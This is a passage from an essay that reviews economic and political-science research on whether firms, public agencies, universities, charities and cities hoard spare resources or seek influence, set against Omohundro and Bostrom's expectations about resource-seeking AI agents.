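- An earlier generation of even stricter laws covered firms in 38 states until the Supreme Court in effect struck those laws down in June 1982. In a study that starts in 1976, nearly half of the "unprotected" years for many firms were years of strong protection.
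- States passed at least 153 laws of five main kinds after 1982, often close together, so a study of one kind may pick up the effects of another.
- Many firms had defenses of their own, such as the "poison pill", which lets a company dilute a raider's stake by issuing rights to all the other shareholders.
- Some firms had lobbied for the laws. Karpoff and Wittry identified 25 in their sample, and for these the laws were hardly an outside event.

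They then repeated the basic test for seven outcomes that earlier studies had examined. The laws appeared to affect all seven until they applied their corrections, which left the effects on profitability, capital spending, growth in plant and equipment, and cash holdings no longer statistically significant. Among the 2,045 firms with their own defenses, the laws had no significant effect on any of the seven outcomes, even without the other corrections.

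Some evidence for the quiet life remains. Overheads still rose, and profitability was still lower under some other forms of protection, including laws that endorsed the poison pill. Karpoff and Wittry want researchers to repair the method rather than abandon it, and they recommend the pill laws as a better source of evidence. *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) uses those laws to study firms' value and their use of pills, but not their slack. Karpoff and Wittry could not retest the findings on wages and plant closures because they did not have the Census data.

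Gormley and Matsa reply that their results hold after excluding the firms that lobbied and controlling for the other laws and court rulings. Their results on cash still conflict directly with Karpoff and Wittry's. This might be because Karpoff and Wittry's data stop in 1995, or because they control for firm size, which Gormley and Matsa regard as a mistake.

Legal scholars have a more basic objection, which is that state antitakeover laws gave managers nothing new if they could already stop a raider with a poison pill. A board can adopt a pill within a day, so every company has one in reserve even if it has never used it. Delaware's highest court approved the pill in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2025) sets out this argument, which Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan made most fully in 2016.

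Baker adds a statistical objection. Because the states acted at different times, the usual method also compares newly protected firms with firms that had gained protection earlier. For example, New York's firms, covered since 1985, are part of the comparison group for Delaware's in 1988. If pay at the New York firms is still rising because of their own law, the method subtracts that rise from the Delaware result. The bias can be large when effects build up over years, as the wage effect seemed to. Baker reran Karpoff and Wittry's tests with newer methods designed to avoid this bias and found little sign that the laws had any consistent effect. *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (Baker 2025), a revised version from November, reaches the same conclusion.

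The objection weakens the case for the quiet life, but it does not strengthen the case for empire building. If the laws gave managers no new freedom, we cannot learn from them how managers use freedom, and the lack of growth in firms would not be evidence of restraint. Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings on wages and plants remain the best reason to think that something did change, since it is otherwise hard to see why pay would rise at one New York factory and not at its neighbor. But these findings need a retest with the newer methods before we can rely on them much.

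### Keeping without seeking

If the laws did matter, the court winners and the protected managers seem to have behaved in opposite ways, since the court winners bought companies while the protected managers opened fewer plants. Managers may keep money they receive but prefer not to seek more. A court award gives them money to keep, whereas a takeover law only gives them more freedom to seek it. Such a firm's resources would grow mainly through windfalls, which is a much weaker tendency than the one Omohundro and Bostrom expect of AI agents.

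The eleven court winners support the first half of this account. Nine paid out little or none of the award in higher dividends, and the money that reached shareholders often strengthened the managers' position. The firms' behavior fits the second half less well. A manager who only wanted to keep the award could have bought government bonds. DASA's managers entered businesses they did not know and, when that failed, tried again. Most of the firms also borrowed more than before, and borrowing is one of the most direct ways a manager can seek more resources.

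The individual firms' records are more mixed. Bio-Rad and Dynamics are among the six that spent the whole award or more on acquisitions, but their awards were small, at 3 and 9 percent of assets. Dynamics bought businesses worth 34 percent of its assets in the four years before the award and 41 percent in the four years after. Bio-Rad's purchases fell from 6 percent to 3 percent. Both may have carried on as usual. Five firms clearly bought more than before: DASA, UNC, Berkey, Diversified and Pennzoil. Three others, San/Bar, Conrac and Jamesbury, had been buying businesses and stopped. The claim that managers keep resources but do not seek them therefore fails for about half of the sample, too often for a general rule, though eleven firms are too few to establish the opposite rule.

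How safe managers feel may explain their behavior better than whether they have received a windfall. The firms that won in court were mostly weak, and in a decade of corporate raids their managers had good reason to fear for their independence. Bertrand and Mullainathan's average manager ran an established manufacturer and had just become less exposed to takeover. In Gormley and Matsa's data, the managers who bought other companies after the laws passed were again those whose firms were closest to trouble. On this view, managers gather resources when their position looks insecure and ease off once it looks secure enough. A satisficer with an aspiration level for security would behave this way, but so would a maximizer who values both job security and leisure, and the evidence from these studies fits both.

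The studies conflict on how the threat of a takeover affects acquisitions. Blanchard and colleagues think that managers diversify partly to deter raiders. If so, a law that protects firms from takeovers should lead to fewer acquisitions and more cash. Gormley and Matsa found more cash but also more acquisitions, which suggests that the threat of a takeover had been restraining managers. A windfall that reached protected and unprotected firms in the same years could help settle the question. Unprotected firms should spend more of the money on acquisitions if managers buy businesses to deter raiders, and protected firms should spend more if the threat of a takeover restrains managers.

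## Budgets and reserves in public agencies and non-profits

Public agencies and non-profits have no shareholders to demand their spare cash and no corporate raiders to take them over. If outside discipline is the main thing that stops organizations from accumulating spare resources, these should accumulate the most. Economists expected agencies to take more than they needed, but as bigger budgets rather than savings.

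### The official who wants a bigger budget

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get. David Friedman sets out the reasoning in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*. Officials are more important when they control more money. The legislature doesn't know what the agency's work costs, but the agency does. The agency therefore finds the largest amount of work that is still worth slightly more to the legislature than it costs, and exaggerates the cost of doing any less.

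Suppose a city council values Q thousand restaurant inspections a year at 100Q − Q² thousand dollars, and each inspection costs $60 (the figures are invented). If the council knew the cost, it would stop at 20,000 inspections, where the value of one more has fallen to $60. It would then pay $1.2 million for work worth $1.6 million. Niskanen's agency instead offers 40,000 inspections for $2.4 million, or none at all. The council has no reason to refuse, since 40,000 inspections are worth exactly $2.4 million to it. The agency ends up twice as large as it should be, with no net gain to the public.

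This agency has no slack, because it spends its whole budget on inspections. Niskanen later gave more weight to the discretionary budget, the part left over after the minimum cost of the work, which resembles the free cash flow that Jensen's managers like to keep. Niskanen (1996) called the original theory clearly incomplete. The change matters a good deal in the example:

| Who decides, and for what | Inspections | Cost of the work | Budget | Slack |
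|---|---|---|---|---|
| An informed council | 20,000 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | None |
| An agency that wants the largest budget | 40,000 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | None |
| An agency that wants the most spare money | 20,000 | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |

Officials who want size produce expansion without slack, while officials who want spare money produce slack without expansion.

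The result also depends on how the council bargains. In 1983 Miller and Moe looked more closely at the legislature's side. Suppose the council first asks for a price per inspection and then chooses how many to buy. If the agency reports its true cost of $60, the council buys 20,000 inspections and the agency gets $1.2 million. If the agency claims $70, the council buys only 15,000 and the budget falls to $1.05 million, so an agency that wants the largest budget does best by reporting the true cost.

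*Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) presented the first direct test of Niskanen's ideas. In the original model, the budget equals the service's full value to the legislature. If the cost of an inspection rose to $66, the agency could offer only 34,000 of them and its budget would fall to about $2.24 million. Spending on a service should therefore fall when the service becomes more expensive. Existing research on government did not support this prediction, or another one about agencies' demand for labor. But the test covers the whole model at once, so it cannot show whether officials don't want large budgets or legislatures don't grant them.

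Later researchers tested the parts of Niskanen's model separately. The chapters in Blais and Dion's *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (1991) cover budget size and officials' careers, how officials vote, their political attitudes, and whether public sector unions affect spending. *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), a Monkey Cage essay on Niskanen's work, describes the overall record as mixed. The model is hard to test partly because its predictions depend on how closely the researcher assumes the legislature oversees the agency.

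Evidence on officials' opinions is less favorable to Niskanen. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) found that senior American federal executives wanted less spending than the general public did, even on matters their own departments handled. This suggests that some of the officials best placed to get large budgets don't want them. It doesn't refute the theory, since an official can favor a smaller government and still fight for their own office's share every year.

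### Better work instead of more of it

Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, offered a different account of what senior officials want, arguing that much of an agency's budget does nothing for the people who run it. For example, a pensions agency might pay out $10 billion a year and spend $200 million on its own staff and offices. If pensions rise by 10 percent, the budget grows by $1 billion, but the officials get no more staff, pay or freedom. Senior officials also do most of the work of winning a larger budget, while junior staff get many of the new jobs and promotions.

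Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather shape their bureau than enlarge it. They prefer a small group of able colleagues, interesting policy work and access to ministers. Managing thousands of clerks brings them little of this, so they may be happy to hand routine work to another agency or a contractor, even if this shrinks their budget.

Like Niskanen's, this theory is about officials' aims, but it predicts the opposite for staff and budgets. The policy work these officials prefer can be demanding, so they are not quite seeking a quiet life. The theory is hard to test with budget data alone, because an official who gives up 5,000 clerks and keeps 200 policy advisers may have lost interest in resources or may have kept the most influential part of the agency. Some agencies have even refused new powers.

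### Saving until September

Many American federal agencies must commit their annual budgets by September 30 or lose the money. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, analyzed 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7 percent of this money in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with the 1.9 percent they would have committed at an even pace. The surge occurred in all the major agencies and was larger than average for things that can often wait, such as building work, office furniture and information technology.

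A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that colleagues in the East called him at 9 p.m. every September 30. The fiscal year had just ended there, and they wanted to know whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left. The contract data fit his story. On the last day of the fiscal year, spending on contracts under $100,000 was 75 percent higher in the Pacific time zone.

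Liebman and Mahoney show that even a careful agency would produce a rush like this, so the rush alone doesn't show that agencies have more money than they need. In their model, the agency doesn't know how urgent its later needs will be, and each extra dollar it spends in a period does less good than the one before. Suppose it has $100,000 for the year, and its needs in each half are equally likely to be light or heavy, with money worth three times as much when they are heavy. If the value of spending grows with its logarithm, the agency should spend $33,000 in a light first half and $60,000 in a heavy one. It therefore spends about $47,000 on average in the first half and has $53,000 left for the second. It spends all of what is left, even if its needs turn out to be light, because it can't keep the money.

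Liebman and Mahoney used official ratings of 686 large IT projects, worth $130 billion, to find out whether the late money was well spent. Projects in the bottom two of five rating bands received 48.7 percent of the money for projects that began in the last week of the year, compared with 8.6 percent for projects that began earlier. A few very large failures account for much of this gap. If every project counts equally, the figures are 10.6 and 5.7 percent.

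The difference came from the judgments of the agencies' chief information officers, since scores for cost and delay barely differed. Ratings fell about as much under officers who had been at their agency for three years or less and were less likely to remember the rush, so memory of it doesn't seem to explain the lower ratings. The drop was also similar when Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same contracting office, which suggests that it doesn't come from badly run offices that are always late.

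The Department of Justice is an exception to the usual rule. Since 1992 it has been able to move unspent money, up to 4 percent of its annual revenue, into a fund for IT and similar projects in later years. The share of spending that agencies committed in the last week was:

| | IT | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

If the department had won this permission because it was unusually good at planning, its other spending should have been steadier too. The evidence on quality is much thinner, because only one of the department's 15 rated IT projects began in the last week. That project got the department's highest rating.

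Rules can therefore determine whether an agency keeps its slack or spends it. The Justice Department carried over $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006. A researcher who counted reserves every October would find them there, but not at an agency that had spent the same surplus on furniture. The second agency was no less inclined to save, and had done so for most of the year until the rules made it stop in September.

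Liebman and Mahoney prove that an agency allowed to carry over unspent money will carry over nothing if Congress is free to cut its next budget by the same amount. At least one senator, Tom Coburn, criticized the Justice Department for keeping money it had not needed. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulations, agencies that could rely on keeping their savings would get the same value from budgets 13 percent smaller.

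These agencies maximize, but the same rules would also affect one that satisfices. If its managers had met all their targets by August, they could return the remaining money, but Congress might conclude from the surplus that the agency needs less. Managers who only want the same budget next year therefore have a reason to spend it, so the September spending rush is weak evidence that officials always want more money.

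### Universities after a crash

University endowments are a better place to look for hoarding, because universities can keep the money indefinitely. An endowment is a fund of past gifts and investment gains that helps pay for the university's work. A typical rule is to pay out 5 percent of the fund's average value over the past three years. If the fund was worth $80 million, $90 million and $100 million in those years, the university gets $4.5 million this year. A crash in the following months should not change that payment.

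In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2010), Brown, Dimmock and colleagues checked whether universities keep to such rules. They followed about 200 American universities with doctoral programs from 1986 to 2009, a period with two severe market crashes. They compared universities of the same type (public or private) in the same state and year, so the results don't simply reflect economic conditions. A 10 percent investment loss reduced that year's payout by 8 to 11 percent, depending on the method, while a 10 percent gain raised it by at most 3 percent.

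The payouts of 69 endowments could be compared with their universities' own formulas. When an endowment lost a sum equal to 10 percent of the university's annual budget, its payout rate was about half a percentage point lower than the formula required. The usual rate is about 5 percent of the endowment's value, so this is a cut of roughly a tenth.

A university that keeps an endowment for hard times should draw on it more heavily when money is short, so precaution doesn't explain the cuts. Legal limits don't explain them either. Many states used to restrict spending from gifts that had fallen below their original value, but Brown and colleagues found much the same results when they accounted for these restrictions.

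The universities also cut faculty and support staff to protect their endowments. After an endowment loss equal to 10 percent of the budget, they had 2.9 percent fewer tenured and tenure-track faculty than otherwise similar universities, and the number fell by a further 6.1 percent the next year. The number of support staff, such as secretaries, fell by 6.5 percent in the first year. The number of administrators did not change noticeably, which Williamson might have expected.

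Brown and colleagues suspected that university presidents care about the size of the endowment itself, because it can affect their pay and prestige, so they compared each endowment with its value when the president took office. The payout cuts came entirely from universities where the endowment was within 10 percent of that value, which made up about one in eight observations. At the others, losses had no significant effect on the payout rate.

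This pattern resembles satisficing more than maximizing. A president who wanted the largest possible endowment would protect it at any size, whereas these presidents seem to have aimed not to leave the university with less than they had inherited. Their own interests may explain why they chose that target. If so, satisficing explains why they protected the endowment less when it was far from the target. Under this explanation, however, presidents whose endowments had already fallen far below the target should also have tried to rebuild them, and the study found no clear sign that they did.

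Universities may have had less suspicious reasons for keeping money in the fund. NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), a summary of an early version of the study, reports that universities with more money in private equity, hedge funds and other assets that are hard to sell made larger staff cuts. Those universities may have been short of cash. Universities may also have wanted to buy while prices were low. Research described in Institutional Investor's *Are Endowments Contrarians?* found that endowments invest after crises. Either reason could explain why universities respond to losses and not to gains, but not why the cuts depended on the president's starting point.

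Precaution is more visible in what endowments own. Rosen and Sappington's *What Do University Endowment Managers Worry About?* found that universities with less predictable income from other sources, such as tuition and grants, put less of their endowment into private equity, hedge funds and venture capital. So a university can invest cautiously and still refuse to use its endowment as insurance after a crash.

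Bulman (2025), in *The Effect of Endowments on Access to Selective Colleges and Universities*, studied 201 private American institutions from 2003 to 2023, comparing those of similar rank with different investment returns. The institutions kept nearly all of their returns and spent more in later years as their endowments grew. Doubling the endowment raised core spending by 23 percent, or about $15,000 per student, but did not increase the number of students. The richer institutions became more selective and rose in the rankings.

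The colleges' reserves and costs both grew, but the colleges did not expand as a business might. The extra spending may include both absorbed slack and improvements in teaching, but the accounts don't show how much went to each. Rankings may also keep raising a college's aspiration level for reserves, because its rivals' endowments are growing too.

### Charities that cannot pay a dividend

*Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (Core, Guay and Verdi, 2006) covers a much wider group of 8,727 American non-profits from 1992 to 2001, mostly in health, education, the arts and human services. The median organization held cash and investments equal to 47 percent of its other assets, compared with 6.5 percent for the companies Opler and colleagues studied.

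Precaution explains some of the differences in reserves among non-profits. Those with unstable income held more, while large ones and those able to borrow held less. But together with the organization's state, industry and year, these features explained only 24 percent of the variation. Core and colleagues treated reserves above the predicted amount as excess. Of the non-profits that entered the top quarter for excess reserves, 62 percent were still there five years later, compared with 39 percent of companies.

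Over two years, organizations with lasting excess reserves did not increase their investment or program spending significantly more than others, although their spending should eventually have risen if they had been saving for a new building or program. Those in the top quarter also spent 1.8 percentage points less of their total expenses on charitable programs and paid their chief executives about 8 percent more. Core and colleagues conclude that managers were benefiting at the expense of the organization's purpose.

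That conclusion is now in doubt. Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"*, reproduced the link between excess reserves and higher pay, but found that lasting excess reserves were in fact associated with growth in buildings and equipment. When they changed the statistical model to fit the theory better, excess reserves were associated with a larger share of spending on programs and with lower pay. If a reasonable change of method reverses the link with pay, the data are poor evidence about managers' motives.

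The reserves may persist for a simpler reason, which is that the law forbids non-profits to distribute profits to the people who control them. Chrysler could promise its excess cash to shareholders, but a charity has no shareholders, and Core and colleagues point out that returning gifts to donors would be impractical. The charity can therefore only spend the money on its work or keep it. If it has more than it needs and no good new project, it will look like a hoarder for years, whether its managers are greedy, cautious or slow to come up with new projects.

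### How much cash does a city need?

Local governments, unlike charities, can return a surplus by cutting taxes. In *Why Do Cities Hoard Cash?*, Gore (2009) found that American municipalities held more cash when their revenue was volatile, came from fewer sources or was growing quickly. Larger governments and those that received more money from their state held less. Most of these patterns are consistent with cities saving as a precaution. But cities with a lot of cash also spent more on administration and on city managers' salaries and bonuses, and Gore found no evidence that those with excess cash reduced taxes.

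Hand, Pierson and Thompson (2016), in *A Replication Study of "Why Do Cities Hoard Cash?"*, confirmed the link between uncertainty and reserves, including in a larger dataset, but objected to the conclusion that cities hold too much cash. A treasurer may know of risks that a statistical model leaves out, such as a failing bridge or a shrinking employer.

Finance officers often rely on a rule of thumb. The Washington State Auditor's *FIT Data Stories* (2021) recommends a minimum reserve of two months' average spending, while noting that no single figure suits every government. A treasurer who follows this rule is satisficing as a precaution. But the rule sets only a minimum, so it doesn't cover what to do with a surplus in a good year. *Toward a Theory of Fiscal Slack*, a study of 145 American cities from 2007 to 2012, found larger reserves where the city had run a surplus the year before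 and where residents had higher incomes. At least part of a city's reserve therefore seems to be money left over, as in Cyert and March's theory.

The state a city belongs to is also one of the best predictors of its reserves. Pierson, Thompson and Thompson (2022), in *Accounting for the State Fixed Effect for Municipal Cash Reserves*, found that differences in cities' finances and in state institutions together account for more than 80 percent of the state's importance as a predictor. Two equally cautious treasurers in different states can thus hold very different amounts.

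## Do organizations gather influence as well as reserves?

A city that saves two months' spending is safer, but it has no more say over its neighbors. Worries about AI are mostly about influence over others, not about money. In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that power is a property of a relationship. Possessions such as wealth matter in some relationships and not in others, so he left them out of his general theory. In his account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence increases with how much B wants what A controls, and decreases if B can get the same thing elsewhere.

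Suppose the print shop lends its $60,000 to the paper supplier. If no bank will lend to the supplier, the shop can ask for early deliveries and expect to get them. But if three banks are willing, the supplier can borrow from one of them and repay the shop tomorrow, and the shop gains only interest. The shop's influence depends on whether the supplier can borrow elsewhere, since the sum is the same in both cases. Reserves do affect power indirectly, because a shop with three months' paper in its storeroom depends less on the supplier, which reduces the supplier's power over it.

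### Controlling what you depend on

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built a theory of organizations on this idea in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Their central thesis, which Nienhüser quotes in *Resource Dependence Theory*, is that we have to look at an organization's surroundings to understand its behavior. The surroundings create uncertainty, and people who can deal with it gain power inside the organization. They influence who becomes an executive, and the executives decide what the organization does. For example, a company whose main problem is regulation may end up with a lawyer in charge.

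According to resource dependence theory, organizations try to control whatever they depend on. The print shop could buy a paper mill, buy paper jointly with another printer, offer its banker a seat on the board, or campaign against a tariff on paper. Controlling what it depends on is a narrower aim than gaining influence in general, and a satisficer could have it. Once the paper supply is safe enough, the owner has no reason to control the ink supply too.

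The theory was popular long before anyone tested it well. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, called it more of "an appealing metaphor" than a basis for research, partly because it didn't separate how much two firms depend on each other in total from how unequal their dependence is. If a small ink maker's dependence on a big printer scores 9 out of 10, and the printer's dependence on the ink maker scores 1, the total is 10 and the gap is 8. Two firms that both score 7 have a higher total, 14, and no gap.

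Casciaro and Piskorski found that this distinction mattered for mergers among American public companies from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers between industries, while unequal power was an obstacle. Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain that either kind of dependence gives a firm a motive to merge, but a weaker firm is better able to overcome a stronger partner's resistance if the partner needs it too. The firms that would gain most from controlling their partners are therefore often the least able to do so.

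Mutually dependent firms trade heavily with each other and can save money by merging, so their mergers are not clear evidence of a desire for power. But the wider evidence supports the theory's basic prediction. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Johannes Drees and Pursey Heugens found that organizations respond to dependence by forming alliances, sharing directors and merging, and that these arrangements make them more autonomous.

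Even a firm that cares only about profit may have a reason to stop short of dominating its partners. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that unequal partners quarrel over fairness and therefore trade less, especially when they depend heavily on each other. In a hypothetical case, two equal firms split a gain of $100,000 evenly. If one became dominant and took 70 percent, but resentment cut the total gain to $60,000, the dominant firm would get $42,000 instead of $50,000. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported their prediction.

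### The same few firms lobby every year

Firms also depend on governments, which set their taxes, buy their products and decide whom they may hire. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 listed American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent lobbied the federal government in any of those years, even though listed companies are larger than most. That figure excludes lobbying by trade associations, so it understates how many firms were represented.

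Firms that lobbied rarely stopped. A firm that had lobbied one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96 percent of lobbying spending came from firms that had lobbied the year before. Median spending was a modest $164,000 a year, though Microsoft spent $58 million over the whole period.

Kerr and colleagues explain this persistence with the cost of getting started. A new entrant has to find lobbyists, teach them its business, and get to know politicians. In simplified form, a firm that did not lobby last year will start if

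B + O ≥ F

where B is this year's benefit minus running costs, O is the value of being able to lobby later without paying to start again, and F is the cost of starting. A firm that already lobbies has paid F, so it continues as long as B + O is at least zero. Suppose that in a quiet year B is −$20,000, O is $50,000 and F is $150,000. The sum of $30,000 is enough to keep an existing lobbyist going but far too little to attract a new one. Two firms with identical interests can therefore behave differently because of their pasts.

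The data fit this account. Lobbying in one year raised a firm's chance of lobbying the next by 65 percentage points in one statistical model and 44 in another, after allowing for differences between firms. But the equation describes a maximizing firm, and a satisficing firm that repeats its routines would also keep lobbying.

A 2004 change in the limit on H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreign workers temporarily, provided a further test. The annual limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 because the laws that had raised it expired on a date set years before. Kerr and colleagues studied 171 firms with many patents, most of them very large. The share that lobbied on skilled immigration doubled from 6 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2004, and every firm that did so in 2004 had already lobbied on some issue in 2003. Some of the firms that began lobbying on skilled immigration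 hardly used the visas. Firms that had not lobbied in the previous three years almost never started, even if they used the visas heavily.

That last group was small, since about 70 percent of the 171 firms lobbied at some point. But in the full sample of 3,260 firms, only Nike went from not lobbying on any issue in 2001–2003 to lobbying for skilled immigration in 2004–2006. A firm that needed visas could also have left the lobbying to Microsoft, because a higher visa limit would help every employer. When Kerr and colleagues accounted for lobbying by other firms in the same industry, their broader estimates hardly changed, so this kind of free riding is less likely to explain the persistence in general.

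### Does spare money lead to politics?

Larger firms are more likely to lobby. Firms that lobbied had, on average, about four times the sales of firms that did not. *How and When Firms, Industries, and Executives Have Political Influence*, an October 2025 research summary from the University of Arkansas, likewise reports that a firm's own characteristics, including its size, age and visibility, most affect its lobbying, pursuit of government contracts and campaign contributions.

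Size is a poor measure of slack, though, since a huge retailer may have little to spare. If firms lobbied mainly because they had money left over, many should start in good years and stop in bad ones, but firms that lobbied had a 92 percent chance of continuing, so few could have followed that pattern. Among firms that lobbied, sales were also only weakly correlated with lobbying spending (0.28).

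Firms donate much more to charity than to political campaigns. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) cites a study of 15 large corporations that gave $1.6 billion to charities in 1998 and $16 million to political campaigns. Some of the charitable gifts may also have bought goodwill among politicians, but if these firms had mainly wanted to buy influence with their spare money, they probably would not have given charities a hundred times as much as campaigns.

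### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why people spend so little on American politics when government decisions are worth so much. Campaigns cost about $200 million that year. By 2000 they cost $3 billion, but the federal government spent $2 trillion. Ansolabehere and colleagues give figures for several industries, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

| Industry | Donations in 2000 | What was at stake | Donations per $1,000 at stake |
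|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | $0.10 |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | $0.15 |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports | $1.30 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in subsidies to the whole energy industry | $20 |

The comparison exaggerates the stakes, since a defense contractor keeps only the profit on a contract and might have won it anyway, but this is not enough to explain the gap. One estimate implied that $192,000 in donations from the sugar industry in 1985 preserved price supports worth more than $5 billion over five years. If donors could earn such returns, other firms should have started donating too. Yet 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC), the kind of fund through which a company's managers donate to candidates.

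A PAC could legally give a candidate $10,000 per election cycle, but the average donation was $1,700. Only 4 percent of donations were at or near the limit, so the law was not what kept PACs from giving more.

Ansolabehere and colleagues think donations are small because they buy little. They reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC money changes how members of Congress vote. In three out of four tests, the money had no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. They also analyzed the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings, which score members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote with business. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while a change in the seat's party was associated with a shift of more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of the money disappeared.

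Most campaign money came from some 21 million individuals, who gave an average of about $115. Ansolabehere and colleagues compare them to people who give to charity or public radio because they enjoy taking part. Politicians can raise money from these donors, so they don't need to sell favors to firms. Top executives gave about the same share of their income to politics as the rest of the country did, roughly $50 for every $100,000.

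This explanation works better for donations than for influence as a whole. Almost all the studies measured recorded votes, so they would miss a donor who persuaded a committee to change a clause or drop a bill before anyone voted on it. Interest groups also spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC donations, $3 billion against $300 million in 1997–1998. Lobbying does not reliably benefit firms either. *Corporate Political Activity, Public Policy Uncertainty, and Firm Outcomes* (2017), a meta-analysis of 93 American studies, attributes this to firms' uncertainty about whether they will get the policy they want and how it will affect them.

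The sums have grown since. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, counted a record $4.4 billion in federal lobbying in 2024 and projected that the year's federal elections would cost at least $15.9 billion. That is about five times the campaign spending in 2000, while the economy has not quite tripled. Lobbying still came to only about 65 cents for every $1,000 the federal government spent in 2024.

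Low political spending doesn't prove that firms have little influence. If a factory employs half a town, the mayor will take its manager's calls even if the company has never made a donation. By Emerson's definition, the company has power because the town depends on it. Political spending is only one way to seek influence, and a firm that already has plenty may not need to spend.

### Agencies that turn work down

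Government agencies sometimes refuse new tasks that could give them more influence. The political scientist James Q. Wilson collected examples in *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989). According to a summary of the book by the policy consultant davekasten, the Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp program, two-thirds of its budget. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less oversight by the Pentagon.

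The best-known case is the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and drugs. Wilson had studied the bureau for an earlier book, *The Investigators* (1978), and had advised one of its directors. FBI agents usually investigated crimes that had already happened. In a kidnapping, for example, the victim's family wants help, and the case may end in a rescue and an arrest. Drug buyers and sellers, however, don't call the police. According to the Kirkus review of *The Investigators*, undercover drug agents often had to instigate purchases themselves, and critics complained that they caught small dealers but not the big wholesalers.

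The FBI did not want drug enforcement work, even though it came with money. J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the bureau until 1972, wanted to keep his agents away from the temptations of undercover work with cash and drugs. The bureau also recognized that it could never "solve" drug trafficking as it could a kidnapping. By the time Wilson's 1989 book appeared, the government had brought the FBI into drug enforcement, but *Getting Down to Details*, Reason's review of the book, notes that the bureau was still a reluctant participant.

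Wilson explained this by saying that public executives mainly want autonomy, not bigger budgets, new powers or more staff. The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co* quotes his definition of autonomy as an agency's ability to act independently of those with authority to constrain it. An agency gains autonomy by earning so much goodwill and prestige that its critics have a lot to lose by attacking it. The FBI had an extraordinary amount of goodwill and prestige, and a few corrupt drug agents could have ruined both.

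Davekasten concludes from the book that bureaucracies don't want to accumulate power and prefer to carry on with what they already do. That may be true of the Social Security Administration, whose staff were proud of getting pension checks out on time. When Congress also made them decide who was disabled enough to qualify for benefits, morale collapsed and the agency missed its deadlines. But the FBI fits the claim poorly. It could make its critics afraid to attack it, which gave it considerable influence, and Hoover turned down drug work partly to keep that influence. After the Second World War he also proposed that the FBI run a worldwide intelligence service, but the Truman administration rejected the plan.

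Wilson's cases show that agencies sometimes refuse new programs, but not how often. An agency that fights a new program makes a more interesting story than one that quietly accepts it, so the collection may contain more refusals than a random sample would.

### Agencies that built their own power

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes American agencies that sought new tasks and got them between 1862 and 1928. Post Office officials expanded rural home delivery, and the department later won the right to run savings banks and carry parcels, despite opposition from bankers and private express companies. At the Department of Agriculture, the chemist Harvey Wiley campaigned for the food and drug law of 1906, and the forester Gifford Pinchot gained control of the national forests from the Department of the Interior.

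Carpenter argues that these officials succeeded because they had a reputation for doing things nobody else could do and supporters in many groups, from farmers to women's clubs. Politicians found it easier to give them what they wanted than to oppose them. The Interior Department had neither advantage and did not gain similar independence, which supports the argument better than successes alone would.

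Carpenter and Wilson both stress reputation in explaining how agencies become independent, but they differ on what officials do with it. Hoover protected the FBI's reputation by avoiding drug enforcement, while the Post Office used its reputation to take on new tasks such as carrying parcels. The type of task may explain the difference. Carrying parcels suited an organization that already visited every farm, and voters could easily see when it succeeded. Drug enforcement suited the FBI badly and offered no clear success. On this view, officials seek influence when it fits their work and improves their standing, and avoid it when it threatens either.

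### Unwilling, or unable?

An organization that doesn't gather influence may not want it, may find that gaining it takes too many resources, or may never have thought of it. In *Hold Back or Held Back?*, Crook, Craighead and Autry (2017) raise a similar question about firms that don't use their power over a trading partner.

Refusals are the best evidence that some organizations don't want more influence. An agency that is offered a task with funding doesn't need to campaign for it, so the effort of gaining influence can't explain why it refuses. The Department of Agriculture even tried to get rid of a program it already had. But the refused tasks also had drawbacks, such as scandal or unpleasant work, so the refusals show that officials don't accept influence unconditionally, but not that they don't want it.

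Small political donations are weaker evidence that firms don't want influence, because even a firm that badly wanted it would give little if donations don't change votes. The blocked mergers and Hoover's rejected plan suggest the opposite, because in those cases somebody had a reason to seek control and a stronger party stopped them.

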